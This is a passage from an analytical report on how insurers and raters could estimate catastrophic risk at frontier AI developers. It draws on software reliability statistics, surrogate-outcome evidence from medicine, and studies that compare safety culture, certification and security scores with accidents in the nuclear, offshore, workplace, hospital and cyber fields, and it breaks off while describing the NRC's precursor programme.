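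Assuming too high a false-positive rate can also lead people to underestimate the chance that a positive result is correct. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, while the estimate that the three researchers thought best gave 5.3 per cent. Similarly, if a developer's intrusion alarm has never gone off falsely and the staff assume the highest false-alarm rate that the record allows, they may dismiss the first real theft as a false alarm.

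This method is hard to apply to frontier AI because there is no old agent. An insurer has to get the prior elsewhere, and with so little data, the prior will largely determine the answer.

### What testing can prove

Engineers had this argument about software decades ago. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to fail less than once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a program met such a target. They calculated what an observer with no prior belief should conclude after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for a further t hours is

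t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the program would first have to be observed running without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Applied to nine developers with four years without a catastrophe, the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of a clean fifth year. Many people would put the chance of a catastrophe next year far below 20 per cent. They may be right, but their confidence comes from their beliefs about how the models and safeguards work, not from the record. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation.

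Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew more than elevenfold. Any fix may also introduce a new fault.

These calculations require test cases that resemble real use. A developer can test whether a model will help with weapons by asking it a large sample of dangerous questions, but an attacker will keep looking for a question that works rather than picking questions at random.

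An engineer may argue that a program is reliable because the team followed a method that has always worked before. Process ratings rest on this kind of argument. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone with no prior belief should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer that has released ten models safely under the same procedure would therefore have a 1 in 12 chance of failure on the next release. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh release is like the other ten, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

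Good test results and a good process together justify more confidence than either alone, though the improvement is not dramatic in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. They also clarified that they had not set a fixed limit on what anyone could prove, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. But they found little hard evidence that the practices recommended in safety standards improve the chances of success. Engineers who relied on one major standard still disagreed about how much its practices improved reliability, even though their industry had far more products to study than frontier AI has.

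### Nine companies are too few

Researchers usually test a score by correlating it with outcomes. They cannot do that with catastrophes, because no developer has had one, and a correlation requires outcomes that vary. They could use near misses instead if they had a reliable count for each of, say, nine companies.

To check whether a correlation r could be due to chance, statisticians calculate t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²). With nine companies, t must exceed about 2.36 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so r must exceed about 0.67. That is a high threshold, given that social scientists consider even 0.3 quite strong, according to the essay *When is correlation transitive*.

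If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of nine companies would have less than a one in five chance of finding a significant result. A four in five chance would require about 47 companies. Researchers who compared a safety culture survey with the performance of American nuclear plants had dozens of sites. Grading the same nine companies every year helps only a little, because a careful company tends to stay careful and each new grade mostly repeats the last.

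If the true correlation were 0.4, a statistically significant result would also exaggerate it, because only an observed correlation of at least 0.67 would be significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.67 runs from 0.01 to 0.92, so the score could be anything from almost useless to excellent. An insurer would learn just as little from a non-significant result, because a study this small would usually miss a score that worked.

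### The surrogate problem

A surrogate measure is a frequent event that researchers use in place of a rare one, assuming that the two are correlated. Suppose a score counts weaknesses in a developer's practices. If the score correlates 0.4 with near misses, and near misses correlate 0.4 with catastrophes, the score may also correlate positively with catastrophes, but these two figures don't guarantee it.

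It does not follow. If the two known correlations are a and b, the third lies anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a and b are both 0.4, the range is 0.16 ± 0.84, or −0.68 to 1.00. At −0.68, companies with worse practices would tend to have fewer catastrophes.

The range is so wide because near misses account for only 16 per cent (0.4 squared) of the variation in the score, and the same share of the variation in catastrophes. The remaining variation in the score could be perfectly correlated with the remaining variation in catastrophes, either positively or negatively. *When is correlation transitive* proves that if nothing else is known about the three quantities, the best guess is the product of the two correlations, here 0.16. Researchers would need about 300 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

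The third correlation is certain to be positive only when the other two, a and b, satisfy a² + b² > 1 (a result of Langford and colleagues, restated in Wiseman and Sørensen's 2017 *Bounds with Imperfect Instruments*). If a and b are equal, each must be above 0.71.

The relationship between near misses and catastrophic risk could reverse. Good security keeps out ordinary criminals, who cause most near misses. But the companies with the best security may also have the most capable models, and those may be the only models a foreign intelligence service tries to steal. These companies would then have few near misses and the highest risk of a catastrophic theft.

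### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

In medicine, a reversal like this killed people. Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients by March 1989 and tried the drugs on them. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, who were then randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already done well on the surrogate.

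The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

Counting less serious events would not have given a warning. The final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference between the drug and placebo groups in fainting, repeat heart attacks, heart failure or several other non-fatal problems, but 43 patients on the drugs died from abnormal heart rhythms, compared with 16 on placebo. Minor AI incidents might also stay level while the risk of a disaster rises, and any attempt to validate safety scores against them has to allow for this.

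Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways in which a treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the real outcome. All of them have plausible equivalents in AI safety:

- The treatment may do harm by a separate route. A tool that monitors every internal system may catch more intruders, but it also gives anyone who takes it over access to everything.
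- Something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, as the capability of the model does in the example of the intelligence service.
- The treatment may improve the surrogate for some patients and the outcome for others. A new rule might prevent near misses at companies with weak models and do nothing at the companies where a theft would be catastrophic.

### When to trust a surrogate

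*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two easily confused questions about a surrogate. The first is whether patients who do well on it live longer. The second is whether a treatment that improves it also lengthens life by a predictable amount. For a good surrogate, the answer to both is yes, and only a collection of randomised trials can answer the second.

Breast cancer provides an example of each result. Patients whose tumour disappears before surgery later have less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events of other patients. But across twelve trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on those later events. Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate for drugs that target one type of breast cancer after surgery, where a treatment's effect on it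 explained 85 per cent of the variation in its effect on overall survival.

For AI, the first question is whether developers with fewer near misses have fewer catastrophes. The second is whether a developer that reduces its near misses by changing its practices also becomes less likely to have a catastrophe. An insurer that offers a discount for better practices assumes that the answer to the second question is yes. To test this directly, researchers would need data on many such changes, including some that were followed by catastrophes.

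In the meantime, raters can ask for weaker evidence. A surrogate outcome deserves more trust if it is a step toward the catastrophe, such as an intrusion that reaches the model weights, rather than a typing error in a safety report. It deserves even more trust if changes that reduce it also reduce something closer to the catastrophe, such as how often hired attackers manage to copy the weights.

A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the effect of treatment on the time before the disease worsened explained 98 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival in one group of trials, but only 46 per cent in a later and larger group. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new treatments that patients could receive once their disease had worsened. Near misses at AI developers can also become a less reliable surrogate, because developers react to what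 they observe. If companies rebuild their defences after each near miss, the one with the most near misses may end up the safest.

### Causal risk models

When there are no data on a type of catastrophe, analysts can break it into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault, with a branch wherever a barrier might hold or fail. Regulators can also start such a model from a fault that actually occurred and calculate the chance, given that fault, of damage to the reactor core.

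Suppose capable thieves try to steal a developer's model weights twice a year. In the earlier example, an automatic cut-off fails one time in ten and an engineer overlooks an intruder one time in five, so one attempt in fifty succeeds. If one theft in twenty leads to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 2 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 500. A security score would have to predict the share of attempts that succeed. A developer whose barriers let through one attempt in 200 would have a quarter of the risk, if the thieves and their plans stayed the same.

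Multiplying the probabilities is often the weak point of such a calculation, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, hoping the programs would fail on different inputs. Backup programs improved reliability, but by much less than they would have if failures had been independent, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others. A thief skilled enough to get past the cut-off may likewise be good at hiding from the engineer. If the engineer misses such a thief half the time, the yearly risk rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 200.

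Jackson and colleagues object more fundamentally that nuclear methods assume analysts can list the ways a system might fail, whereas a general-purpose model in an open environment can fail in ways nobody has listed. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with a probability attached to each link, can at least represent failures that depend on one another, and analysts can update them as test results come in. But they need many probabilities, and experts have to supply them for most of the links that matter in AI.

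### Structured expert judgement

In a structured exercise, the organisers define each quantity precisely, ask every expert separately for a best estimate and a range, and record the experts' reasons. An ordinary panel instead discusses the question as a group and often adopts its most confident member's answer. Some organisers of structured exercises also ask test questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as their stated confidence implies.

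Testing experts this way is an improvement because it exposes overconfidence and shows how far the panel disagrees, but it is limited by the choice of test questions. Accurately estimating how many phishing attacks a company will suffer next year doesn't show that an expert can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the main obstacles to using Bayesian networks. Experts, like raters, also tend to share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

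### Pricing written scenarios

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that an agency write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each story's probability and the losses it would cause. The agency would publish the result for each story, then start on the next. Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding up the products gives an expected loss from all the scenarios so far.

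The idea has a precedent in the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Because the scenario specified the location and wind direction, each insurer could work out which of its policies would be affected. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to design a cheap nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway.

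A detailed scenario is easier to price and to criticise. Underwriters could also use the method to value a safety practice by pricing the same scenario for two developers, only one of which restricts access to its weights. But the Atlanta exercise mainly covered insurers' losses, not the probability of the attack, and for AI the probability is harder to estimate than the losses.

Carpenter and colleagues admit that when no catastrophe occurs, the underwriters' estimates cannot be checked against real outcomes. The researchers' mathematical model allows for errors but assumes that they average out to zero. If all the underwriters are too optimistic in the same way, pricing another hundred catastrophe stories will not reveal it. Catastrophes that nobody has imagined are missing from the total, and the researchers warn that people who have imagined many may underestimate how many remain. Criterion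 contamination is also a risk because underwriters may build a developer's safety ratings into their prices.

### How much weight a clean record deserves

Insurers often have to combine a judgement of this kind with a customer's own history. Actuaries do it with a credibility formula:

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the length of the customer's record and k is the weight of the prior judgement, expressed as an equivalent amount of experience. The customer's own record gets a share Z of the total weight, and the prior judgement gets the rest. The same formula applies to the contrast agent. With 167 patients and a prior equivalent to 28 patients, Z is 0.86, so the record gets most of the weight.

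For a frontier developer, the underwriter's judgement should count for more than the developer's loss record. Suppose an underwriter covers a $500 million loss and judges its yearly probability to be 2 per cent. The expected loss is $10 million a year, before expenses and profit. If the underwriter is about 95 per cent sure that the true probability is below 6 per cent, the judgement carries as much weight as roughly 50 company-years of loss data, while the developer has only four years without a loss.

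- Z = 4 / (4 + 50), or 7.4 per cent.
- The new probability is 7.4 per cent of zero plus 92.6 per cent of 2 per cent, or 1.85 per cent.
- The premium falls from $10 million to $9.26 million.

If the underwriter gives each year half the weight of the next because the models have changed, the four years count as less than two and the saving falls from $740,000 to about $360,000. A loss in the fifth year would have a much larger effect, raising the estimate to 3.6 per cent and the premium to about $18 million if all five years were counted in full.

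If the underwriter believes that a high security score halves the risk, a developer with such a score starts from a probability of 1 per cent and a premium of $5 million. The score saves the developer $5 million a year, nearly seven times the saving from four clean years. The developer would need 50 clean years before its own record counted for as much as the underwriter's judgement.

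## Comparisons of process scores with accident rates in other industries

An underwriter who believes that a high security score halves the risk needs a reason for choosing that figure, and there is not yet one from frontier AI. Other industries have had enough injuries, gas leaks, deaths and break-ins for researchers to compare them with process scores, and better scores have often been associated with somewhat fewer of these incidents. There is less evidence for outcomes that are closer to a disaster.

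### Safety culture at American nuclear plants

Serious accidents at nuclear plants, as at AI developers, are too rare to use for ranking operators. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, therefore used less serious events to measure safety performance. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the United States, about safety culture, meaning the shared beliefs and habits that determine how seriously an organisation takes safety. They received 2,876 usable replies, about 46 per site. Staff rated 110 statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers analysed 60 of them, including statements that safety took priority over production goals and that the respondent was not afraid to report mistakes to a supervisor.

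The researchers averaged the answers at each site and correlated the averages with eleven performance measures, first for 2010 and then for 2011. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Measure | Where it comes from | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | Plant records | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
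| Safety complaints to the regulator | Staff and contractors | −0.21 | **−0.36** |
| Inspection findings with a wider cause | Inspectors | **−0.39** | −0.20 |
| Findings about human performance | Inspectors | **−0.28** | −0.12 |
| Findings about how the site spots and fixes problems | Inspectors | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Recurring weaknesses that worry the regulator | Regulator's staff | −0.23 | **−0.26** |
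| Level of regulatory oversight | Inspection findings and plant data | −0.23 | **−0.30** |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | Plant measurements | **−0.27** | **−0.45** |
| Events caused by human error | Plant records | **−0.36** | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | Plant records | −0.11 | **−0.31** |
| Staff injuries | Plant records | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, and the strongest accounts for only a fifth of the variation between sites. If the correlation is −0.4 and the distributions are bell-shaped, the site with the better score will also have the better record in about 63 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. An insurer with thousands of customers could make money with that level of accuracy, but a regulator deciding whether a particular plant is safe would want much more.

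With 22 correlations tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce only about one false positive. A strict correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a correlation of about 0.38. Only the correlations with the inspection findings of 2010 and the chemical impurities of 2011 meet that standard. The researchers also tested nine components of the survey separately, such as training quality, which brings the total to 220 correlations. Nearly a hundred are significant, compared with the eleven that chance would produce, but these results are not independent of one another. For example, the component for management's commitment to safety has a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score.

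Three of the links from 2010 had disappeared a year later, and four new ones had appeared. With 63 sites, the 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.36 runs from −0.12 to −0.56, so most of these changes could be noise. Morrow and colleagues suggest, though, that a weak culture lets problems build up until the regulator has to step in, which would explain why the link with regulatory oversight became significant only in 2011. The 2010 figures are also a poor test of prediction because they cover the whole calendar year, so staff who filled in the survey in July may have been thinking of a shutdown in March.

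Five of the eleven measures depend heavily on inspectors' judgements, and two of those are subsets of a third. The regulator uses its "wider causes" categories to pick up problems with safety culture, so when they correlate with a survey of safety culture, staff and inspectors have probably noticed the same weaknesses. That correlation is decent evidence of construct validity, but little evidence about accidents. The complaints measure is also partly circular, since many of the people who complain to the regulator work at the surveyed sites. The measures of shutdowns and chemical impurities are more independent, and both correlated with the overall score in both years.

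Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Koves for INPO, the industry's inspection body, which owns the survey data. The Commission was drafting a policy on safety culture, so both employers had an interest in showing that the idea was useful. Some of the Commission's advisers were unconvinced when Koves and Barnes presented early results that November (transcript in Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee*, 2010). The chairman, Dennis Bley, worried that the half of staff who replied might differ from the half who did not. He also suspected that one or two plants accounted for the whole shutdown result, since most plants had no shutdowns. Nobody checked during the meeting. The published figures for 2010 vary more than he expected, from zero to 5.1 shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, with an average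 of about one.

Another adviser, Mario Bonaca, recalled taking part years earlier in similar studies that found no correlation. Koves said that INPO had once analysed a survey of its own and also found none, which he attributed to the method of analysis. He may have been right, but if comparisons that find no correlation go unpublished, the published correlations will look stronger and more consistent than they should.

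### Gas leaks on Norwegian platforms

A leak of oil or gas on an offshore platform can start a fire or explosion, so leaks are a better stand-in for major accidents than minor injuries such as sprained ankles, and they happen often enough to count. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), by Kongsvik and colleagues, compared leaks on 28 installations with 2,188 people's answers to an oil and gas company's survey. Such surveys measure safety climate, which is employees' current perceptions of how much their employer values safety.

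Installations with worse survey scores had more leaks over the following twelve months, and the survey explained more of the variation than technical indicators did. This is one of the few results in which a process score preceded events that could have started a disaster. However, the scores also correlated with leaks in the twelve months before the survey. Workers' answers may reflect leaks they had already noticed, and an old platform with worn pipes will probably leak again the next year regardless of its staff's views. A stricter test would be whether the survey improves on a forecast based only on the previous year's leaks.

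Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues analysed 49,500 responses to eight offshore surveys between 2001 and 2015. They found only "some support" for the idea that climate and working conditions predict leaks and spills.

The surveys were less useful for decisions about a single platform, which are the ones a manager has to make. Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, looked back at three Norwegian installations that had come close to a major accident. Only one had scored below the industry average a year before, so a rater who used the surveys to pick out dangerous platforms would have missed the other two. The changes over time were so small that the researchers doubted whether any manager would have acted on them. Three cases cannot refute a correlation, since a modest one allows for many exceptions.

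### Certificates and self-selection

Many companies buy a certificate showing that they manage workplace safety to a recognised standard. The best-known standard was OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has replaced. An auditor checks that the company has the required processes, but the company can pass without a low injury rate. In this respect the certificate resembles a rating of an AI developer's safety framework.

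Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries for two reasons. Safer companies may be more likely to seek a certificate (self-selection), or the work of earning and keeping it may prevent injuries. A before-and-after comparison helps to separate the two. In a hypothetical case, injuries at newly certified sites fall from 8 to 6 per hundred workers, while injuries at similar uncertified sites fall from 10 to 9. The certified sites now have a third fewer injuries than the uncertified ones. But if their injuries had fallen at the same rate as at the uncertified sites, they would have gone from 8 to 7.2, so certification can account for only the drop from 7.2 to 6, or about 17 per cent.

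Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, compared certification to the safety management standard OHSAS 18001 with injuries and illnesses at American workplaces between 1995 and 2016. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to adopt the standard, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20 per cent.

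The certification industry had a stake in the study's result. Ten certification bodies supplied the names and dates of just over 1,300 certificates, according to LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from a company that sells them. BSI, another certifier, says the analysis centred on roughly 300 certified establishments. The injury figures came from a compulsory government survey, which protects the study from the most obvious bias, although employers fill in the forms. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) told potential customers that the research "eliminates all doubt", but LRQA's guest described the evidence of a reduction in the most severe cases as rather imprecise.

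There is still some doubt that certification itself reduces accidents. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) followed 805 certified Danish workplaces and 12,297 similar uncertified ones. The certified group had 14 per cent fewer severe accidents two years before certification and 15 per cent fewer three years after it. These figures suggest that safer workplaces sought certification but did not become any safer as a result, unless they had already improved while preparing for the audit. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) matched certified Korean workplaces with uncertified ones and found better safety arrangements in the certified group but no significant difference in injuries or deaths. In two smaller Spanish studies mentioned by LRQA, however, the companies that sought certificates had worse accident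 records than those that did not, perhaps because they had more to fix.

An insurer can charge a certified company less even if certified companies have fewer accidents only because safer companies choose to certify, since the company is still a better risk. But if the discount becomes large enough to attract everyone, careless companies buy the certificate too, and the certified group becomes no safer than average if certification itself prevents no accidents.

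### When an audit earns a discount

The Canadian province of Alberta has tried something close to what Weil proposes for AI. Employers who pass a safety audit receive a Certificate of Recognition and can pay up to 20 per cent less for workers' compensation insurance if they also bring their claims costs below a target. McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*, matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 others. After certification, injuries that kept someone off work fell by 14 per cent more than at the uncertified firms (confidence interval 12 to 17 per cent).

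A broader measure, which also counted injured people who stayed at work on lighter duties, fell by only 3 per cent more. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same programme, offers two explanations. Certification may have made injuries less serious, or certified firms may have become better at finding desk work for people with injured backs. If the second explanation is right, part of the improvement was in how firms managed claims.

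The same report, which the provincial government funded, also compares injuries with audit scores. Among firms with ten or more employees, lower scores generally went with higher injury rates. Small employers took a simplified audit, and their scores had no relationship with injuries. Almost half of them scored 100 per cent, so the audit could not distinguish among those employers, and McLeod and colleagues suspect that it was not identifying safer firms at all. They also found no benefit from certification in oil and gas, perhaps because the uncertified firms there held other safety certificates.

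Results elsewhere in Canada were similar or better. ConstructConnect, a trade publication, reports that one study found a 28 per cent reduction in lost-time injuries in Ontario. University researchers prepared the study for a safety association and the provincial insurer. The firms in Ontario's programme were much larger than those in other provinces, which may explain part of the difference.

### Hospitals

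Hospitals should provide a fairer test, because many patients die in them and every death is recorded. *Association Between Hospital-Reported Leapfrog Safe Practices Scores and Inpatient Mortality* (Kernisan, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared death rates with a score from the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that large American employers set up to improve the care they pay for. Hospitals scored themselves on a list of recommended practices. The study matched 155 hospitals to records of about 1.8 million stays and adjusted for how ill the patients were. The death rates were 1.97, 2.04, 1.96 and 2.00 per cent, from the lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals to the highest.

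The score did not predict deaths, possibly because hospitals exaggerated or because staff can follow a recommended practice, such as a surgical checklist, without much care. Also, most people who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there, so even a real reduction in fatal mistakes might hardly change the total number of deaths.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) found little difference in death rates between hospitals that had paid a private accreditor and hospitals that relied on state inspectors. The study used the records of more than four million older patients. For 15 medical conditions, 10.2 per cent of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 per cent at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. For surgery,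 the rate was 2.4 per cent in both groups. Every hospital had passed some kind of inspection, so the study cannot show what would happen without any.

Process measures predicted deaths when they recorded treatments already known to work. In *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates*, Werner and Bradlow (2006) checked how consistently 3,657 hospitals gave recommended care, such as aspirin for heart attack patients. The 30-day death rate was 0.6 percentage points lower at a hospital at the 75th percentile on the heart attack measures than at one at the 25th. The gaps for heart failure and pneumonia were mostly smaller. Choosing a hospital by these measures would have helped a patient a little, but less than the proven value of the drugs might suggest, probably because hospitals also differ in many ways the measures didn't cover.

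### Security certificates, outside scans and breaches

Security is the one practice for which AI developers and ordinary companies face some of the same attackers. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims, but it owns the scheme and wants more organisations to join. A raw comparison would also overstate the certificate's effect if careful organisations were more likely to apply. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 known software vulnerabilities and found that the five protections would fully or partly block attackers from exploiting nearly all of them. That explains why the scheme might work against common attacks, but the researchers did not count actual breaches.

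Other raters scan a company's network from outside, without asking the company anything, and look for signs of neglect such as badly configured servers or computers sending out spam. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) trained a program on 258 such features and more than a thousand reported incidents. The program correctly flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of those that did not.

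With those error rates, most of the organisations the program flags will not suffer a breach if breaches are rare. If 100 of 10,000 organisations will suffer one, the program flags 90 of them and 990 of the others, so a flagged organisation has about a 1 in 12 chance of a breach. That is still roughly eight times the average risk, which is useful when setting a premium. Some of the researchers turned the method into a business, which the credit-scoring company FICO bought in 2016.

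Later comparisons with insurance data also come from firms with a commercial interest in the results. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, found that 14 measures from the ratings company Bitsight correlated with security incidents, and Bitsight used the finding in its marketing. The finding is plausible because it agrees with Liu and colleagues' work, but an analysis by an independent team with access to the claims would be more persuasive than another vendor announcement.

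All these records consist mainly of incidents caused by ordinary crime and error. Criminals who scan the internet for unpatched computers will first find the companies that neglect their security, so signs of neglect predict well which companies they attack. But a foreign intelligence service that wants one developer's model weights can bribe an employee, which no outside scan would detect.

### Which scores predicted what

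Scores predicted outcomes best when they measured something closely linked to the outcome. In their review of earlier research, Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which employees' safety behaviour predicted accidents in the following year but the safety climate of their group did not. Climate affected accidents through behaviour, and the relationship weakened at each step. Like safe behaviour, aspirin is closely linked to the outcome, because it acts directly on the patient's heart. The Leapfrog score covered dozens of practices that had only a remote effect on any particular death.

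Higher audit scores have also been associated with fewer injuries. British Columbia runs a programme like Alberta's, and the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that construction firms scoring 96 per cent or more had fewer injuries than those that barely passed with 80 per cent. Most of the difference came from six of the audit's 14 parts, notably those covering how firms investigated incidents and how they assessed and controlled hazards.

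No study establishes how long a score stays useful. Most of the successful predictions covered a year or less. A study of 13 offshore installations found weaker links in its second year than in its first, but it was too small for either year's result to be statistically significant. In the nuclear study, the overall score correlated about as well with the following year's results as with those of the survey year. Companies change slowly, so a one-year forecast partly repeats what was already known. None of these results supports a forecast ten years ahead.

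### Why fewer injuries need not mean fewer disasters

Studies in this area most often use injuries as the outcome because injuries are common. But the barriers that prevent injuries differ from those that prevent major accidents. Handrails and protective boots prevent slips, while keeping a reactor from overheating depends on cooling systems, alarms and operators who understand them. If a company spends heavily on preventing slips and neglects reactor safety, its injury rate will still improve.

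The nuclear survey gives weak support to this distinction. Staff injuries were the only one of the eleven measures not significantly correlated with the overall score in either year. But the 2011 correlation of −0.25 narrowly missed the threshold for significance, and two components of the survey (decision-making and a questioning attitude) did reach it. Morrow and colleagues conclude that the injury rate is less relevant to a site's safety culture than the other measures. They also list the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 among the accidents in which investigators blamed safety culture.

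A defender of process scores could reasonably answer that management affects everything, so a firm that investigates a broken finger properly will probably investigate a leaking valve properly too. The leak study is the best evidence for this argument. But injuries and leaks are only surrogates for disasters, and the researchers could not check whether the scores also predicted disasters, because no American reactor melted down in 2010 or 2011 and none of the Norwegian platforms exploded.

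### What could carry over to AI developers

The methods used to study other industries would carry over to AI better than the numerical results. A 20 per cent reduction in injuries at certified American workplaces is no reason to expect 20 per cent fewer thefts of model weights, let alone a 20 per cent lower chance of an engineered pandemic.

Staff surveys would measure safety culture, which today's public ratings hardly cover. Questions about whether colleagues promptly report problems would suit an AI laboratory as well as a power station, and questioning attitude was among the survey components that correlated most often with plant performance. Nine developers are too few to validate the results by comparing companies. One earlier study that Morrow and colleagues cite instead compared work groups within a single manufacturer and found that a worse safety climate predicted more minor injuries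 over the next five months. A developer with 60 teams could similarly test whether a team's survey results predict breaches of the company's access rules. Staff would probably answer less candidly if their answers affected the company's premium. Nuclear staff had less reason to flatter their employer because their survey was presented as research, separate from INPO's evaluations.

Outside scans and insurance claims provide the most directly usable evidence on security. An insurer could reasonably charge a developer with unpatched servers more today, at least for cover against attacks by ordinary criminals. It would need a different test to assess the risk from spies.

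The Canadian audits suggest that ratings of incident response should give extra weight to how well a company investigates what went wrong. A rater could ask for the last ten investigations and check whether the company had fixed the causes. The link with construction injuries does not prove that good investigations would help contain a misbehaving model, but using it to set weights is a better starting point than weighting every item equally.

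Rigour of evaluation has the least support, because none of these studies scored anything much like testing a product for dangerous abilities before release. The closest parallel is scoring hospitals on how reliably they give aspirin, which worked because trials had already shown that aspirin saves lives. Nobody has shown that testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen reduces harm, so a developer could run every recommended test on every model and still be measuring the wrong thing.

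## Precursor analysis in nuclear power and aviation: turning near misses into risk estimates

No American power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island in 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still estimates every year how close the industry came to it. Its analysts take an actual fault and calculate the chance that the plant's remaining defences would also have failed. If these estimates are sound, raters could use them to test their scores without waiting for a catastrophe.

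Core damage means the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. It ruins the plant but does not necessarily harm the public, because a containment building still surrounds the reactor.

### From event report to probability

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, a year after a committee recommended that it study real faults with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure outlined below.

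1. The plant's operator reports the event. The law requires a report when a plant departs from its licence conditions or a safety function fails. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute", because NRC inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe.
2. Idaho National Laboratory compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of power from the grid or a failed emergency cooling system. About 85 per cent of reports go no further.
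3. An NRC analyst checks whether the equipment would really have failed when needed, how long it was out of action, and whether anything else was out of action at the same time.
4. For the cases that remain, the analyst opens a computer model of that particular plant. Whatever failed in reality also fails in the model, and everything else keeps its usual chance of failing. The analyst then allows for repairs the crew could have made.
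5. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the event is serious enough to count as a precursor, the operator has 30 days to comment.

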